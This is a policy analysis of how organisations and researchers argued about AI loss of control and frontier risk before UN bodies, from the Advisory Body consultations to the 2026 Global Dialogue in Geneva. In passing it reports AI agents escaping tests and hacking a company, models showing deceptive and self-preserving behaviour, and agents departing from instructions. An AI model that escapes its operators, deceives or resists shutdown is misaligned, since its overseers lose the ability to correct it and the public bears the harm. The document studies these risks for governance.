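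Other business responses were brief or general. The section on risks in The App Association's *AI Body Interim Report Feedback* (2024) used only 859 of the 3,000 characters available. The association asked for flexible and cost-effective rules and referred the Body to its existing policy recommendations. It did not mention loss of control, but in such a brief and general response, that omission is very weak evidence of what its members believed.

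### Bryson's objection to "AI" as an actor

Bryson, in a response written with her student Barbora Bromová, argued that AI is a collection of programming techniques and digital services that many organisations use for different purposes. Techniques do not act, she wrote, so it makes no sense to ask what "AI" will do to the world. The effects depend on who builds a system, how they build it and what they use it for. When officials talk as if AI itself acts, they make it easier for the people in control to avoid responsibility.

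She wanted the UN to ask instead how digital services have changed what governments can do, and therefore what they owe their residents. She thought the company that sold a product should be responsible for harm it caused, unless the company could prove that someone had misused it. She also suggested that the UN help governments tax and share the wealth that digital services create, including through a global wealth tax.

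This led her to object to AI "observatories", because the word suggests that people have no more control over technology than over the stars. Apollo Research had made this comparison when it presented its proposed Observatory as a successor to institutions that study astronomical and geophysical events. Bryson believed that such language helps companies avoid regulation by making AI seem unknowable. She asked the Body to delete its statement that the science of AI is at an early stage, which she called misinformation.

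Bryson is right that researchers have studied computing for decades and that companies can document how they build and test their products. But Apollo has the better argument about evaluating advanced models. A complete record of a model's training would help investigators find the people responsible, but would not reliably predict how the model would behave in a new situation.

On loss of control, Bryson proposed replacing the Body's sentence about a "rogue" system with one saying that a temporary escape "cannot be entirely ruled out". Bryson's wording added that this description arguably fits stock market "flash crashes", in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes, though people had resolved such incidents quickly.

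This example weakens the link between her two arguments. A flash crash involves many programs and no single actor, yet people briefly lose control. So someone can accept everything she says about the word "AI" and still worry about losing control of particular systems. It remains unclear whether an escape could last. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their tests in July 2026 and hacked another company are a harder case for her than an airline pricing error, although she could fairly reply that OpenAI was responsible for them.

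Bryson agreed with CCIA that governments normally regulate known harms, so law can acceptably lag behind technology. But she supported the compliance function that CCIA wanted to delete. She told the Body that the need for binding rules was much less controversial than the idea of an existential threat, and that it should embrace the rules but not that idea.

### Can the same measures deal with both kinds of harm?

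Safety organisations told people who wanted to start with present harms that the same measures could often deal with both those harms and frontier risks. The Simon Institute had made this argument in 2023. Saad proposed a single precautionary principle that would cover existential risk, large-scale harm to vulnerable populations and the release of model weights.

Independent evaluation is a good test of this claim. Suppose a government wants to use a large language model to help decide asylum applications. An assessor following ECNL's method would consult refugees, check whether the model treated some groups unfairly, and ask whether a rejected applicant could challenge the decision. An evaluator from Apollo would test the model for dangerous capabilities, including deception.

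Both would need access to the system, independence from the company and permission to repeat the work after important changes, and one law could provide all three. But neither could do the other's job, because a model with no dangerous capabilities can still discriminate, and a fair one might have a hidden ability to hack. Refugees could tell an assessor a great deal about unfair decisions, but not whether the model had hidden capabilities.

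The two evaluations may also need different information. Apollo considered tests more thorough if evaluators could examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. CCIA preferred testing to demands for datasets because it thought datasets and algorithms would not necessarily show how a model works in practice. It also wanted to protect companies' competitive advantage. Its position allows behavioural tests but could make deception harder to investigate.

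The safety organisations' answer therefore works fairly well for laws and institutions, but less well for tests. A regulator with ten evaluators would still have to decide how many should look for bias and how many for deception. Some proposed measures also conflict. APC called open-source resources "vital" for inclusive collaboration, while Saad wanted the UN to stop promoting open-source models.

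| Respondent | Loss of control | Assessment or testing | Stopping or excluding systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTICLE 19 | Not mentioned | Published assessments of high-risk systems | Ban on some biometric systems |
| Skoric and Wisniak | Not mentioned | Independent assessors | Ban or moratorium for the most harmful |
| APC | Not mentioned by name | Human rights checks for all new technology | Halt to risky development beyond a threshold |
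| AlgorithmWatch | Existential threat ranked below present harms | Checks on whether AI is necessary and proportionate | Binding rules, but no particular ban |
| USCIB | Not mentioned in its summary | Assessment of specific uses | Not mentioned in its summary |
| CCIA | Not mentioned | Tests of models and applications | Not requested |
| Bryson | Possible for a short time | Transparency about how companies build and test AI | Countries can block services that are illegal locally |

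More respondents asked for assessment or testing than for anything else, although they wanted to examine different things. The precautionary principle also had supporters on both sides, including APC and Saad.

Joint work usually brought together organisations with similar interests. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024), in *AI Global Governance*, assessed international institutions from a human rights perspective for Global Partners Digital and ECNL. The Consumer Technology Association and WITSA, both technology industry groups, filed joint comments. Kiden and 24 co-authors (2024) published a larger academic response, *Responsible AI Governance*, online in November 2024, two months after the Body's final report, although they may have submitted their comments earlier.

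Some rights groups later moved closer to the safety organisations. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, a summary of its evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry, supported investment in AI safety institutes alongside human rights frameworks. In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business named loss of control as a possible cause of large-scale harm and asked for independent verification. But in the same consultation, CCG and GNI (2026) asked the Dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy.

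## Which AI researchers warned UN bodies of catastrophe, and what did they say?

Six outside experts briefed the Security Council at three meetings on AI between July 2023 and September 2025. Two of them, Yi Zeng and Yoshua Bengio, warned that AI could endanger humanity. Jack Clark of Anthropic described misuse and unpredictable systems but did not mention extinction. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk. Fei-Fei Li and Yejin Choi spoke mostly about who could build and use the technology. Outside the Council, researchers asked governments for much more, including an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026.

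### Jack Clark and Yi Zeng, July 2023

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, began by describing a decade of progress in AI. According to the UN Security Council's record, he said that DeepMind had once taught an AI system to play old computer games such as Space Invaders. By 2023, he said, the same techniques could beat military pilots in simulated combat, stabilise the plasma in a fusion reactor and design parts of computer chips. He expected further progress and thought companies would be in charge of it because they had the computers, data and money.

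Clark thought the danger came from misuse and unpredictability. An AI system that helps people understand biology may also help them make biological weapons. Developers also don't understand how their systems work, which he compared to building engines without knowing the science of combustion. As a result, a system may have faults that nobody notices until after its release. Clark said such a system might behave chaotically, but he did not suggest that it might resist correction or that people could permanently lose control of it.

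António Guterres, who spoke just before Clark, used stronger language, telling the Council that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Clark, one of those creators, left that warning out. He may have thought that diplomats at their first formal meeting on AI needed something they could act on.

Clark asked governments to invest in testing. There were no standards, or even best practices, for testing frontier systems, so companies knew far more about their products than governments did. He warned against "grand policy ideas" that had no measurements behind them, and he did not ask for a treaty or a UN agency. Testing is a sensible first step, since a government can't enforce a limit on something it can't measure. It was also an easy request for an AI company to make, because better tests alone would not stop Anthropic from building anything.

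According to the UN's summary of the meeting, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described current AI systems as information-processing tools that seem intelligent but have no real understanding, and said people therefore could not trust them to help make decisions. He nevertheless said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, because "we haven't found a way to protect ourselves from AI's utilization of human weakness".

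On this view, a system does not have to be very intelligent to be dangerous. During a military crisis, for example, a commander might believe a confident but false AI analysis of the other side's plans. But manipulation would probably not lead to extinction, since even a disastrous war would probably leave survivors.

Zeng wanted governments to cooperate on using AI for peace, climate action and biodiversity, areas he said developers had neglected. He suggested using AI to detect disinformation and misunderstandings between countries, and to defend computer networks instead of attacking them.

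### Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, December 2024

On 19 December 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a meeting on AI that Security Council Report called one of the signature events of the US presidency of the Council. The official record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), lists the outside briefers as LeCun and Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University. The Council would eventually hear opposite views from LeCun and Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

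LeCun said that existing systems did not understand the physical world, had no persistent memory and could not really reason or plan. He saw no evidence that they were a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks, and he thought people had exaggerated the danger of AI disinformation.

He did expect machines to surpass human intelligence eventually. But he said superintelligent systems would "do our bidding and remain under our control", because guardrails would shape their behaviour as unbreakable laws would shape people's. He did not explain how developers would build such guardrails.

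Claims about current AI also go out of date quickly. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI cannot plan. LeCun may still have been right about the systems of 2024, and he had predicted dramatic progress, but the attack shows why governments could not rely on his reassurance for long.

LeCun wanted countries to train a free and open foundation model together, using supercomputers in several regions and cultural material in every language. He also wanted them to harmonise their rules so that regulation would not hinder open-source models. He said many governments would not accept a handful of companies controlling what their citizens read and hear. Meta had a commercial interest in lighter rules for open models, as its own Llama models had been downloaded 650 million times since mid-2023. But LeCun agreed with Clark that foundation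 models should go through rigorous testing.

The risks Li named were biased algorithms, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems, and she said researchers still knew too little about their scale. She did not discuss extinction or loss of control. Her main concern was that a few large corporations and countries did most of the innovation. She asked governments to treat AI as "a strategic asset to invest in" as well as a technology to regulate. She also proposed an international research institute that would share resources between countries and set norms for responsible development.

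These meetings are a poor guide to what AI researchers as a whole believed, because the presidency influences who briefs. At the American meeting, for example, one expert rejected existential risk and another did not mention it.

### Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, September 2025

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the next of the three meetings on 24 September 2025. Bengio gave the most complete argument for catastrophic risk that any of the six experts put to the Council. The UN's automatic transcript, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), gives the steps:

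1. AI has improved faster than experts expected, including Bengio himself. If the trend continues, some systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in five years, or perhaps ten. Using AI to do AI research could speed this up.
2. Scientists do not know how to design AI that will always follow instructions and avoid harming people. This already applies to the most advanced existing systems.
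3. If AI surpasses people before scientists solve this problem, it could operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control" and put all of humanity at risk.
4. Governments should therefore plan for this possibility, even if its probability is small.

The third step needs the most support. Bengio's examples included an OpenAI study that he said had found AI "hallucinations" (confident false statements) to be unavoidable with current designs, and chatbots that had endangered people in mental health crises. These examples show that AI is unreliable, but a company can withdraw a faulty chatbot. The loss of control would be irreversible only if people were also unable to stop the system, and Bengio gave the Council no example of that. His recommendation is easier to defend than his prediction, because a government can reasonably prepare for an unlikely disaster if the damage would be permanent.

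He also warned that advanced AI could give a few companies, countries or individuals too much economic, political or military power, and that it could help malicious people develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Besides testing, Bengio asked for much more research into safe AI and mentioned LawZero, the non-profit he had founded to build AI that is safe by design and can check the behaviour of other systems. He supported international red lines and said governments needed "substantial visibility and control" over AI development.

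Bengio also asked for technology to verify compliance with agreements, as inspectors do with nuclear weapons. This responded to one of the main objections to limiting AI, that some countries would cheat. Countries that distrust each other are more likely to accept a limit if they can check that their rivals are complying. Bengio said researchers were working on software and hardware methods for this, but he did not claim that they were ready.

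Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, spoke about access to AI and did not discuss catastrophe. She said developers had concentrated on making models larger, which had produced impressive results but left the most advanced AI under the control of a few companies in a few countries. She added that existing models worked less well in many languages other than English. She wanted governments to fund riskier research into smaller models that learn from less data, along with shared datasets, computing power and training for researchers from countries that lacked them.

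The speakers who followed focused more on weapons and inequality than on Bengio's third step. Lee came closest to it, repeating the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a cute tiger cub that might grow up to devour us. The Associated Press report in Newsday described African leaders' fears of being left behind and calls for human oversight of military AI. According to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, the United States opposed centralised global control of AI. Guterres, who had spoken before Bengio, set out four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent regulation, reliable information in conflicts, and help for countries with little AI capacity. He did not repeat the creators' warning of existential risk he had relayed in 2023.

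Bengio's main point was the risk of losing human control. The United Nations press summary included it, but CADE's account of the meeting mentioned only misuse and the concentration of power.

### Where did the experts disagree?

| Briefer | View of AI's progress | View of catastrophe | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | Rapid, with companies in the lead | Misuse and unpredictable behaviour; extinction not mentioned | Better tests of AI systems |
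| Zeng | Current AI has no real understanding | Risk of extinction, now and later | Cooperation on AI for peace |
| LeCun | Current AI is limited, but will surpass people | No evidence of existential risk from current AI | Open models, with rules that don't hinder them |
| Li | Great promise, with much still unknown | Not discussed | Public investment and a research institute |
| Bengio | Could surpass most people in five to ten years | Possible irreversible loss of control | Safety research, verification and red lines |
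| Choi | Impressive, but too dependent on scale | Not discussed | Smaller models and wider access |

LeCun and Bengio disagreed mainly about whether people could control AI. Both expected it to surpass human intelligence, and LeCun's timeline of "the next decade or two" overlapped with Bengio's. But LeCun assumed guardrails would work, while Bengio said nobody knew how to build reliable ones.

Bengio had the better argument in 2025. LeCun said future AI would be very different from current AI, so the limitations of current systems were little evidence that people could control future ones. This point also weakens Bengio's case somewhat, because the faults of today's chatbots may not carry over to a new design, and he was trying to produce a safer design himself.

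All six except Zeng complained that a few companies had too much power over AI, but their remedies conflicted. LeCun wanted companies to give models away, although Saad's group had already warned the Advisory Body that nobody could take back a released model. Choi's smaller models would help universities and poorer countries, but they could also make Bengio's verification harder, because an inspector can find a data centre full of specialised chips much more easily than a capable model on an ordinary computer.

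### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, two days before Bengio's briefing, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, organised the appeal, titled *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). The signatories warned that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and make engineered pandemics, mass manipulation and unemployment more likely. They said that some systems had already behaved deceptively and that keeping meaningful human control would become harder.

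By mid-2026 the organisers listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations as signatories. Bengio, Zeng and Hinton had signed, as had Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the General Assembly. Some signatories worked for companies that an agreement would restrain. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted signatories with links to Baidu, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. Employees' signatures don't commit their employers, but they make it harder to dismiss the appeal as the work of people who don't understand the technology.

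The appeal also reached beyond safety organisations. Connected by Data, which had written to the Advisory Body about public participation, signed it. This was possible partly because the organisers did not endorse any specific red lines. They offered examples, some about what people do with AI and others about what AI systems do themselves:

- **Uses:** letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control.
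- **Behaviours:** AI that copies or significantly improves itself without permission, helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, or cannot be shut down immediately if people lose control of it.

A group worried about surveillance and a group worried about extinction could both support this list. But governments would have to turn it into rules, and some rules would be much easier to write than others. A state could order its military to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. A ban on AI that people cannot shut down would be harder to enforce, because a developer might not discover that its system resists shutdown until it tries to turn the system off.

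The organisers argued that agreement was realistic because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. They pointed to treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They also cited the 1997 treaty banning landmines as proof that smaller states can create binding rules without the great powers. That precedent is less useful for frontier AI because, while a landmine treaty protects people in the countries that join even if the United States stays out, an AI treaty without the United States or China would not cover most of the companies building the most capable models.

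The timetable has slipped badly. The organisers had hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026 and that the Global Dialogue would list clear and verifiable ones in July. They also hoped that by the end of 2026 either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would start them. Even this plan was less ambitious than the appeal, which called for an agreement with enforcement.

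The July 2026 edition of the campaign's own progress report describes six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty. Participants repeatedly identified the same six areas of danger, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. This is useful preparation, but the report lists no agreement between governments. The Dialogue then produced only a Co-Chairs' summary, and Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is not planned until 2027. With less than a month left, governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

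The organisers also said that political leaders including China's Premier Li Qiang and US Vice President JD Vance had supported binding international guardrails. Vance's inclusion is surprising because his government had told the Security Council that it opposed centralised control.

### The former presidents' report on AGI

A May 2025 report made the most detailed proposals for UN action on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its sponsor, the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly (UNCPGA), is a group of former Assembly presidents that dates from 1992 and, despite its name, has no formal power. It is weaker than Britain's House of Lords, to which David Wood compared it in *Governance of the transition to AGI* on his blog, dw2 (2025), because the Lords can amend and delay legislation. The former presidents cannot vote in the Assembly or require it to debate anything, but they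 can lend their names to an idea and use their contacts to promote it.

Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, chaired the panel that wrote the report. Its members included Bengio, Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

UNCPGA (2025) acknowledged disagreement about when AGI would arrive, but a presentation from The Millennium Project (2025) reported that the whole panel thought it "might well be developed within 5 Years". The reasons included record investment and "scaling laws", which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. The warning is much less urgent in the Korean translation, UNCPGA's *인공 일반 지능(AGI)으로의 전환 거버넌스* (2025), where experts predict AGI within this century. In the Millennium Project's English summary,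 they predict it within this decade.

Glenn later summarised the panel's argument for the former presidents in slides titled *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026). He wrote that AI systems already show deceptive and self-preserving behaviour, while developers are making them more autonomous and connecting them to infrastructure. An AGI might seek power because power would help it achieve almost any goal, and people might then be unable to regain control. The panel also warned of new weapons, attacks on power grids and hospitals, and conflict between states over AGI. It counted the loss of AGI's benefits, such as new medical treatments, as a catastrophic risk too.

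Unlike Bengio's short briefing, this argument includes a reason why a capable system might resist being stopped. But a tendency observed in tests does not show how often a system would act on it elsewhere, or whether it would succeed. Glenn's slides also include the claim that half of surveyed AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction from people's inability to control AI. The slides do not give the survey's date or number of respondents, so diplomats had no way to judge that figure.

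The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four measures:

- a global observatory to follow AGI research and give governments early warnings
- an international system to certify that AGI is secure and trustworthy
- a UN framework convention, which would set shared objectives for managing the risks and distributing the benefits
- a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI

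Only the convention could directly create legal obligations. The panel deliberately kept its proposal for an agency tentative because it thought AGI would be far more complex to manage than nuclear technology. An earlier open letter had been more direct. According to Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*, the letter called for a group of willing states to start drafting a UN convention on AI, which could lead to a specialised agency.

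Some news coverage overstated the report's authority. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* attributed its warning to "the United Nations", although member states had not adopted or endorsed the report.

The report was also less independent of the other warnings than it might appear, because several of the most prominent people behind them were the same. Bengio, Russell and Xue all signed the Red Lines appeal, and Bengio briefed the Security Council the same week.

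The panel submitted the report to the president of the General Assembly, and its supporters later held briefings at UN side events. But under the UN Charter, the Security Council or a majority of member states must request a special session, so the president cannot call one alone. In May 2026, a year after the report, Glenn's slides still listed a request from member states among the ideas "for discussion".

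## How did advocates try to shape the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue?

Advocates tried to influence the rules of the two new bodies in 2025 and the agenda of the first Dialogue in 2026. Researchers at Oxford wanted the Panel to have a permanent working group on AI capabilities and risks, including loss of control, but member states left the choice of working groups to the Panel. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs then put safety in the same session as the compatibility of national rules. In Geneva, the UN's postal agency gave the clearest warning in the first half of that session.

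### What was there to decide?

In 2025 member states had to decide what the Panel would study, how many members it would have, who could serve and who would choose them. These decisions mattered for advanced AI because the Panel covers all of AI. A mandate that named loss of control would have guaranteed that every report covered it. Under a general mandate, whether reports cover it depends on the members, so the selection procedure matters more. A ban on members with ties to companies would protect the Panel's independence but exclude many people who have worked on unreleased models.

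The decision in 2026 was about the Dialogue's themes. The meeting lasts only two days, so a subject without its own session comes up only if individual speakers raise it.

The UN's timeline of the negotiations, *Panel y Diálogo sobre Inteligencia Artificial*, shows how little time outsiders had. They could submit proposals through a form from 1 to 21 February 2025, while governments had their own consultations. The first full text, or "zero draft", followed on 19 March, and delegations went through it five times before the first revision in May. The timeline lists two meetings for outside groups, the second on 2 April. After that, advocates depended on delegations to read their papers and take up their ideas.

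### The Oxford proposal

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets out a complete design for the panel. It is dated 28 April, between the third and fourth readings of the zero draft.

That draft proposed a committee of 40 people elected by the General Assembly and a second committee of 20 experts. Morse and colleagues wanted to replace the first committee with a council of 40 governments, including those of the leading AI countries. The council would approve the experts and the annual report. The experts would draw on four working groups, covering capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and sustainable development.

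The group on capabilities and risks would have given frontier AI a permanent place in the Panel's work. It would have sought an agreed definition of risk, which under the paper's proposal would include malicious use, malfunctions and "loss of control". It could also have proposed thresholds for a system's capability or risk. Morse and colleagues suggested Britain's AI Security Institute as the group's vice-chair because it had helped to produce the International AI Safety Report. This would have avoided duplicating work but given one government's institute a prominent position in a UN body.

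They argued that governments would take a report more seriously after approving it. Any state on the council could have added a dissenting footnote, and a two-thirds majority could have changed the text. If all 40 states voted, 27 could have rewritten a passage on loss of control against the scientists' advice, and 14 could have blocked the whole report.

The table compares the proposal with the UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325.

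| Oxford proposal | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|
| Council of 40 states approves the report and can amend it | No council; 40 experts write the report in a personal capacity |
| Permanent group on capabilities and risks, including loss of control | Panel creates working groups "as needed" |
| Main experts have no current ties to industry or government | Members disclose conflicts of interest; only UN employees are ineligible |
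| Open nominations, a list from the Secretary-General and approval by the council | Open call, a list from the Secretary-General and appointment by the Assembly |
| Half-yearly reports from each group and special reports on urgent topics | One annual report, with thematic briefs if the Panel wants them |
| Annual report in time for the Dialogue | Panel presents the annual report at the Dialogue |
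| Advisory councils for industry and civil society | Informal consultation with outside experts |

The selection procedure is the closest match, but it is weak evidence of influence because the zero draft already included open nominations through the Secretary-General's office. That draft also called for the Panel to present its findings at the Dialogue.

Member states rejected the council, which made the Panel more independent of governments than the Oxford researchers had proposed. Its members can decide whether to write about loss of control, and no government has to approve their wording.

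The negotiations also narrowed the Panel's task. Under the zero draft, the Panel would have assessed the "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" of AI through "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field". The adopted text omits capabilities and provides for a yearly synthesis of existing research. The Panel can still discuss what AI systems can do, since this affects the risks. But its mandate does not include testing models, so it depends on what companies, national institutes and academics choose to publish. This is a particular problem for frontier AI because companies may use their most capable models internally for months before outsiders can study them.

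### Other proposals for the Panel

The Global Digital Justice Forum wanted the Panel to concentrate on AI's effects on society. Five of its members wrote a joint submission, including APC and Global Partners Digital, which had both worked on the UN's earlier AI plans. According to IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum’s Submission to the UN Survey*, they asked for systematic study of AI's effects on human rights, economies, politics and the environment, with attention to regional differences and groups such as Indigenous people. The summary does not mention loss of control.

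The Forum wanted to exclude "industry-backed stakeholders" from the Panel, whereas Morse and colleagues at Oxford would have allowed up to three people with outside ties in each working group. The Forum also wanted the Panel to recommend policies, but member states ruled that out. It warned governments not to use the two bodies as an excuse to delay regulation.

In its submission, the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden suggested rapid briefings on urgent developments, including "breakthroughs in general AI". This would have helped more with frontier AI, because an annual report can be out of date soon after publication if a company releases a much more capable model. The Panel Co-Chairs' updates to the General Assembly partly meet this need.

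The Lab also wanted the Panel to give governments advice they had not asked for, audit safety frameworks and settle disputes over matters such as algorithmic discrimination. Member states gave the Panel none of these powers. The Panel has 40 members, within the range of 35 to 50 that the Lab had suggested, but that number was already in the zero draft.

Both organisations worried about who would pay for the Panel. The Lab wanted fixed annual funding from the UN, and the Forum wanted to prevent donors from influencing the Panel's agenda. The UN General Assembly instead told the Secretariat to support the Panel from existing resources and encouraged voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations. Donations must be public, but an AI company may still help pay for the body that assesses the risks of its products.

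### How did the Co-Chairs choose the themes?

Resolution 79/325 lists seven subjects for the Dialogue, beginning with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. None mentions frontier AI or loss of control. The resolution left the choice of main topics to the two Co-Chairs, so advocates only had to persuade them.

Advocates had little time to influence the Global Dialogue's themes. The Co-Chairs asked for ideas on the themes in a letter of 18 March 2026, according to *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) by South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. They published their own proposal on 1 April, the date given in Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Written submissions were due by 30 April, so organisations that submitted near the deadline were commenting on an existing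 proposal.

The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* reduced the seven subjects to four sessions. It combined safety with "interoperability" (making different countries' rules work together) and scheduled that session at the same time as the one on human rights, so anyone attending alone would have had to choose between them.

Before July, the safety session's subtitle changed from "responsible and interoperable approaches" in the draft to "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", the final version given in UN Web TV's *Thematic discussion 3*. The government plenary also got a new title, "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all". Both changes were small, and neither gave safety more prominence.

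In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had offered a more direct plan for frontier AI, calling for shared capacity to make frontier models safe and a "Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework". The Co-Chairs could have held a session on evaluating the most capable models, which would have fitted within the resolution's first theme.

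### What did organisations ask of the Dialogue?

The online form let each organisation choose up to four of the seven themes and explain its choice in 300 words. The Centre for Future Generations and the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) chose the same four: safety, interoperability, human rights, and transparency and oversight. The Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi chose three of these, with training and resources for developing countries as its fourth. All three organisations chose safety, but they wanted different discussions on it.

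The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that works on European technology policy, asked how much autonomy each AI system has and whether anyone governs it. Its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* proposed measuring an "autonomy gap", the difference between the autonomy the law allows a system and the autonomy it has in practice. For example, if a law requires an official to decide every benefit claim but officials approve whatever the software recommends, the software is making decisions that the law reserves for people.

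This approach could reveal a gradual loss of human control long before any system resisted its operators. The think tank warned that such transfers of autonomy are hard to reverse because people build their working habits around them. Its evidence is weaker than its idea, because the Enforcement Tracker it said measures the gap records public enforcement actions under European digital laws. A country with no such actions might have companies that comply or a regulator that is inactive.

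CFG also wanted governments to report their autonomy gaps every year and frontier developers to submit data on their systems' autonomy and capabilities. It proposed building verification into AI chips so that neutral inspectors could check records of training runs. The proposal was one answer to Bengio's request to the Security Council for verification technology.

It also called for a link with the UN's disarmament office, arguing that the military was giving autonomy to AI fastest. Member states had already made that difficult by limiting the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI.

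IHRB mentioned loss of control only once, but its proposals were stronger than many that safety organisations had made in 2023 and 2024. It wanted companies to have binding duties to disclose risks before deploying high-risk systems and to undergo independent audits and adversarial testing. It also wanted governments to agree on when to pause or prohibit deployment. It asked the Dialogue to address what leverage exists when a major company refuses to take part or comply. This was a good question for governments, but the Dialogue has no authority over companies and can only discuss it.

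The Delhi centre, writing with the Global Network Initiative, wanted safety talks to cover more than frontier risks, with particular attention to vulnerable people in poorer countries, such as the workers who label data for AI companies. Its two examples of frontier risks, nuclear and biosecurity, concern weapons, so it was not specifically objecting to discussion of loss of control.

All three organisations wanted better ways to audit AI, so the Dialogue could have started with auditing. Even with a common audit procedure, they would still have argued about whether auditors should look first for hidden capabilities, unlawful autonomy or abuse of workers.

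### What did people say about loss of control in Geneva?

Before the meeting, the UN's news site gave the danger of catastrophic harm from AI more prominence than the programme did. In *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, Kawamori (2026) asked whether AI could benefit everyone without causing such harm. Bengio said there that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. Global Issues (2026) republished the article under the same title.

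António Guterres opened the Dialogue on 6 July. He said the question was whether people would govern AI together "or let it govern us", according to the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2026). His remark is ambiguous in the same way as Biden's in 2023, but Guterres was more specific about the remedy. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, said the next day that he had called for common standards for frontier systems and common ways to check them.

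Finlay co-chaired the safety session on 7 July with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. Government speakers alternated with speakers from companies, universities and other organisations, which gave outsiders a much better position than they have in the general debate. Nobody used the phrase "loss of control" in the first half of the session, according to the automatic transcript, United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

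The representative of the Universal Postal Union came closest, citing the warning in the Panel's preliminary report that science cannot guarantee that autonomous AI agents will follow instructions. The representative said there was growing evidence of agents departing from them, and argued that if an AI system holds a parcel at customs, a person should be accountable for the decision and the customer should be able to challenge it. That rule is reasonable for parcels, because their owners can get them back, but it would not help with an agent that nobody could stop.

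Bogantes said agents that act for people or institutions need verifiable identities, traceable instructions and "effective revocation", meaning that someone can withdraw the agents' permissions. Revocation should work well for stopping an agent that uses the access its owner gave it, but less well for one that has stolen a password or copied itself elsewhere.

Several other speakers talked about human control in a different sense:

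- **Brazil** wanted people to keep final control over decisions that involve AI. Its examples included jobs, credit, education and public services.
- **France** said some models were already leaving the market because they were "too dangerous to put in anyone's hands". It asked for independent evaluation before companies release models.
- **Leonardo Cervera Navas**, of the European Union's data protection authority, compared AI with fire, which people must handle carefully and never leave unsupervised.
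- **Seema Malhotra**, a British minister, described her country's work on testing advanced AI and said national institutes were developing a shared understanding of frontier risks.

Only France's remark clearly described a grave danger, apparently from what people might do with the models. Cervera Navas's comparison is useful but limited, because watching a fire prevents damage only if the watcher can put it out.

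Sam Gregory, director of the human rights organisation WITNESS, objected to making catastrophe the priority. He said that when people discuss safe AI, "the instinct is to reach for catastrophic risk", although a more widespread harm already exists. People can no longer tell which images and recordings are real, and politicians can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated. He wanted a working group on authentic content before the next Dialogue. The harm he described is serious, but being widespread does not by itself make it more important than a less likely disaster that could kill millions. His criticism also had little bearing on the session, since hardly anyone before him had discussed catastrophe.

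Much of the discussion was about making rules compatible. Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys explained why this is difficult. Under one international standard, he said, "transparency" means being able to explain a model, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. A company that satisfies one requirement may still fail the other. Such differences matter to firms that work in many countries, but making two sets of rules fully compatible would not make either set adequate for frontier AI.

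Safety specialists from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on frontier risks, and from the International AI Safety Report were due to speak later in the session. At an ITU meeting a year earlier, Concordia's head, Brian Tse, had named loss of control as one of four frontier risks, according to Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025).

A researcher from an Indian centre for responsible AI missed the session because she could not get a visa in time, according to the speaker who replaced her. The replacement used most of the slot to ask for systematic reporting of AI incidents, which safety organisations had also requested in 2023 and 2024.

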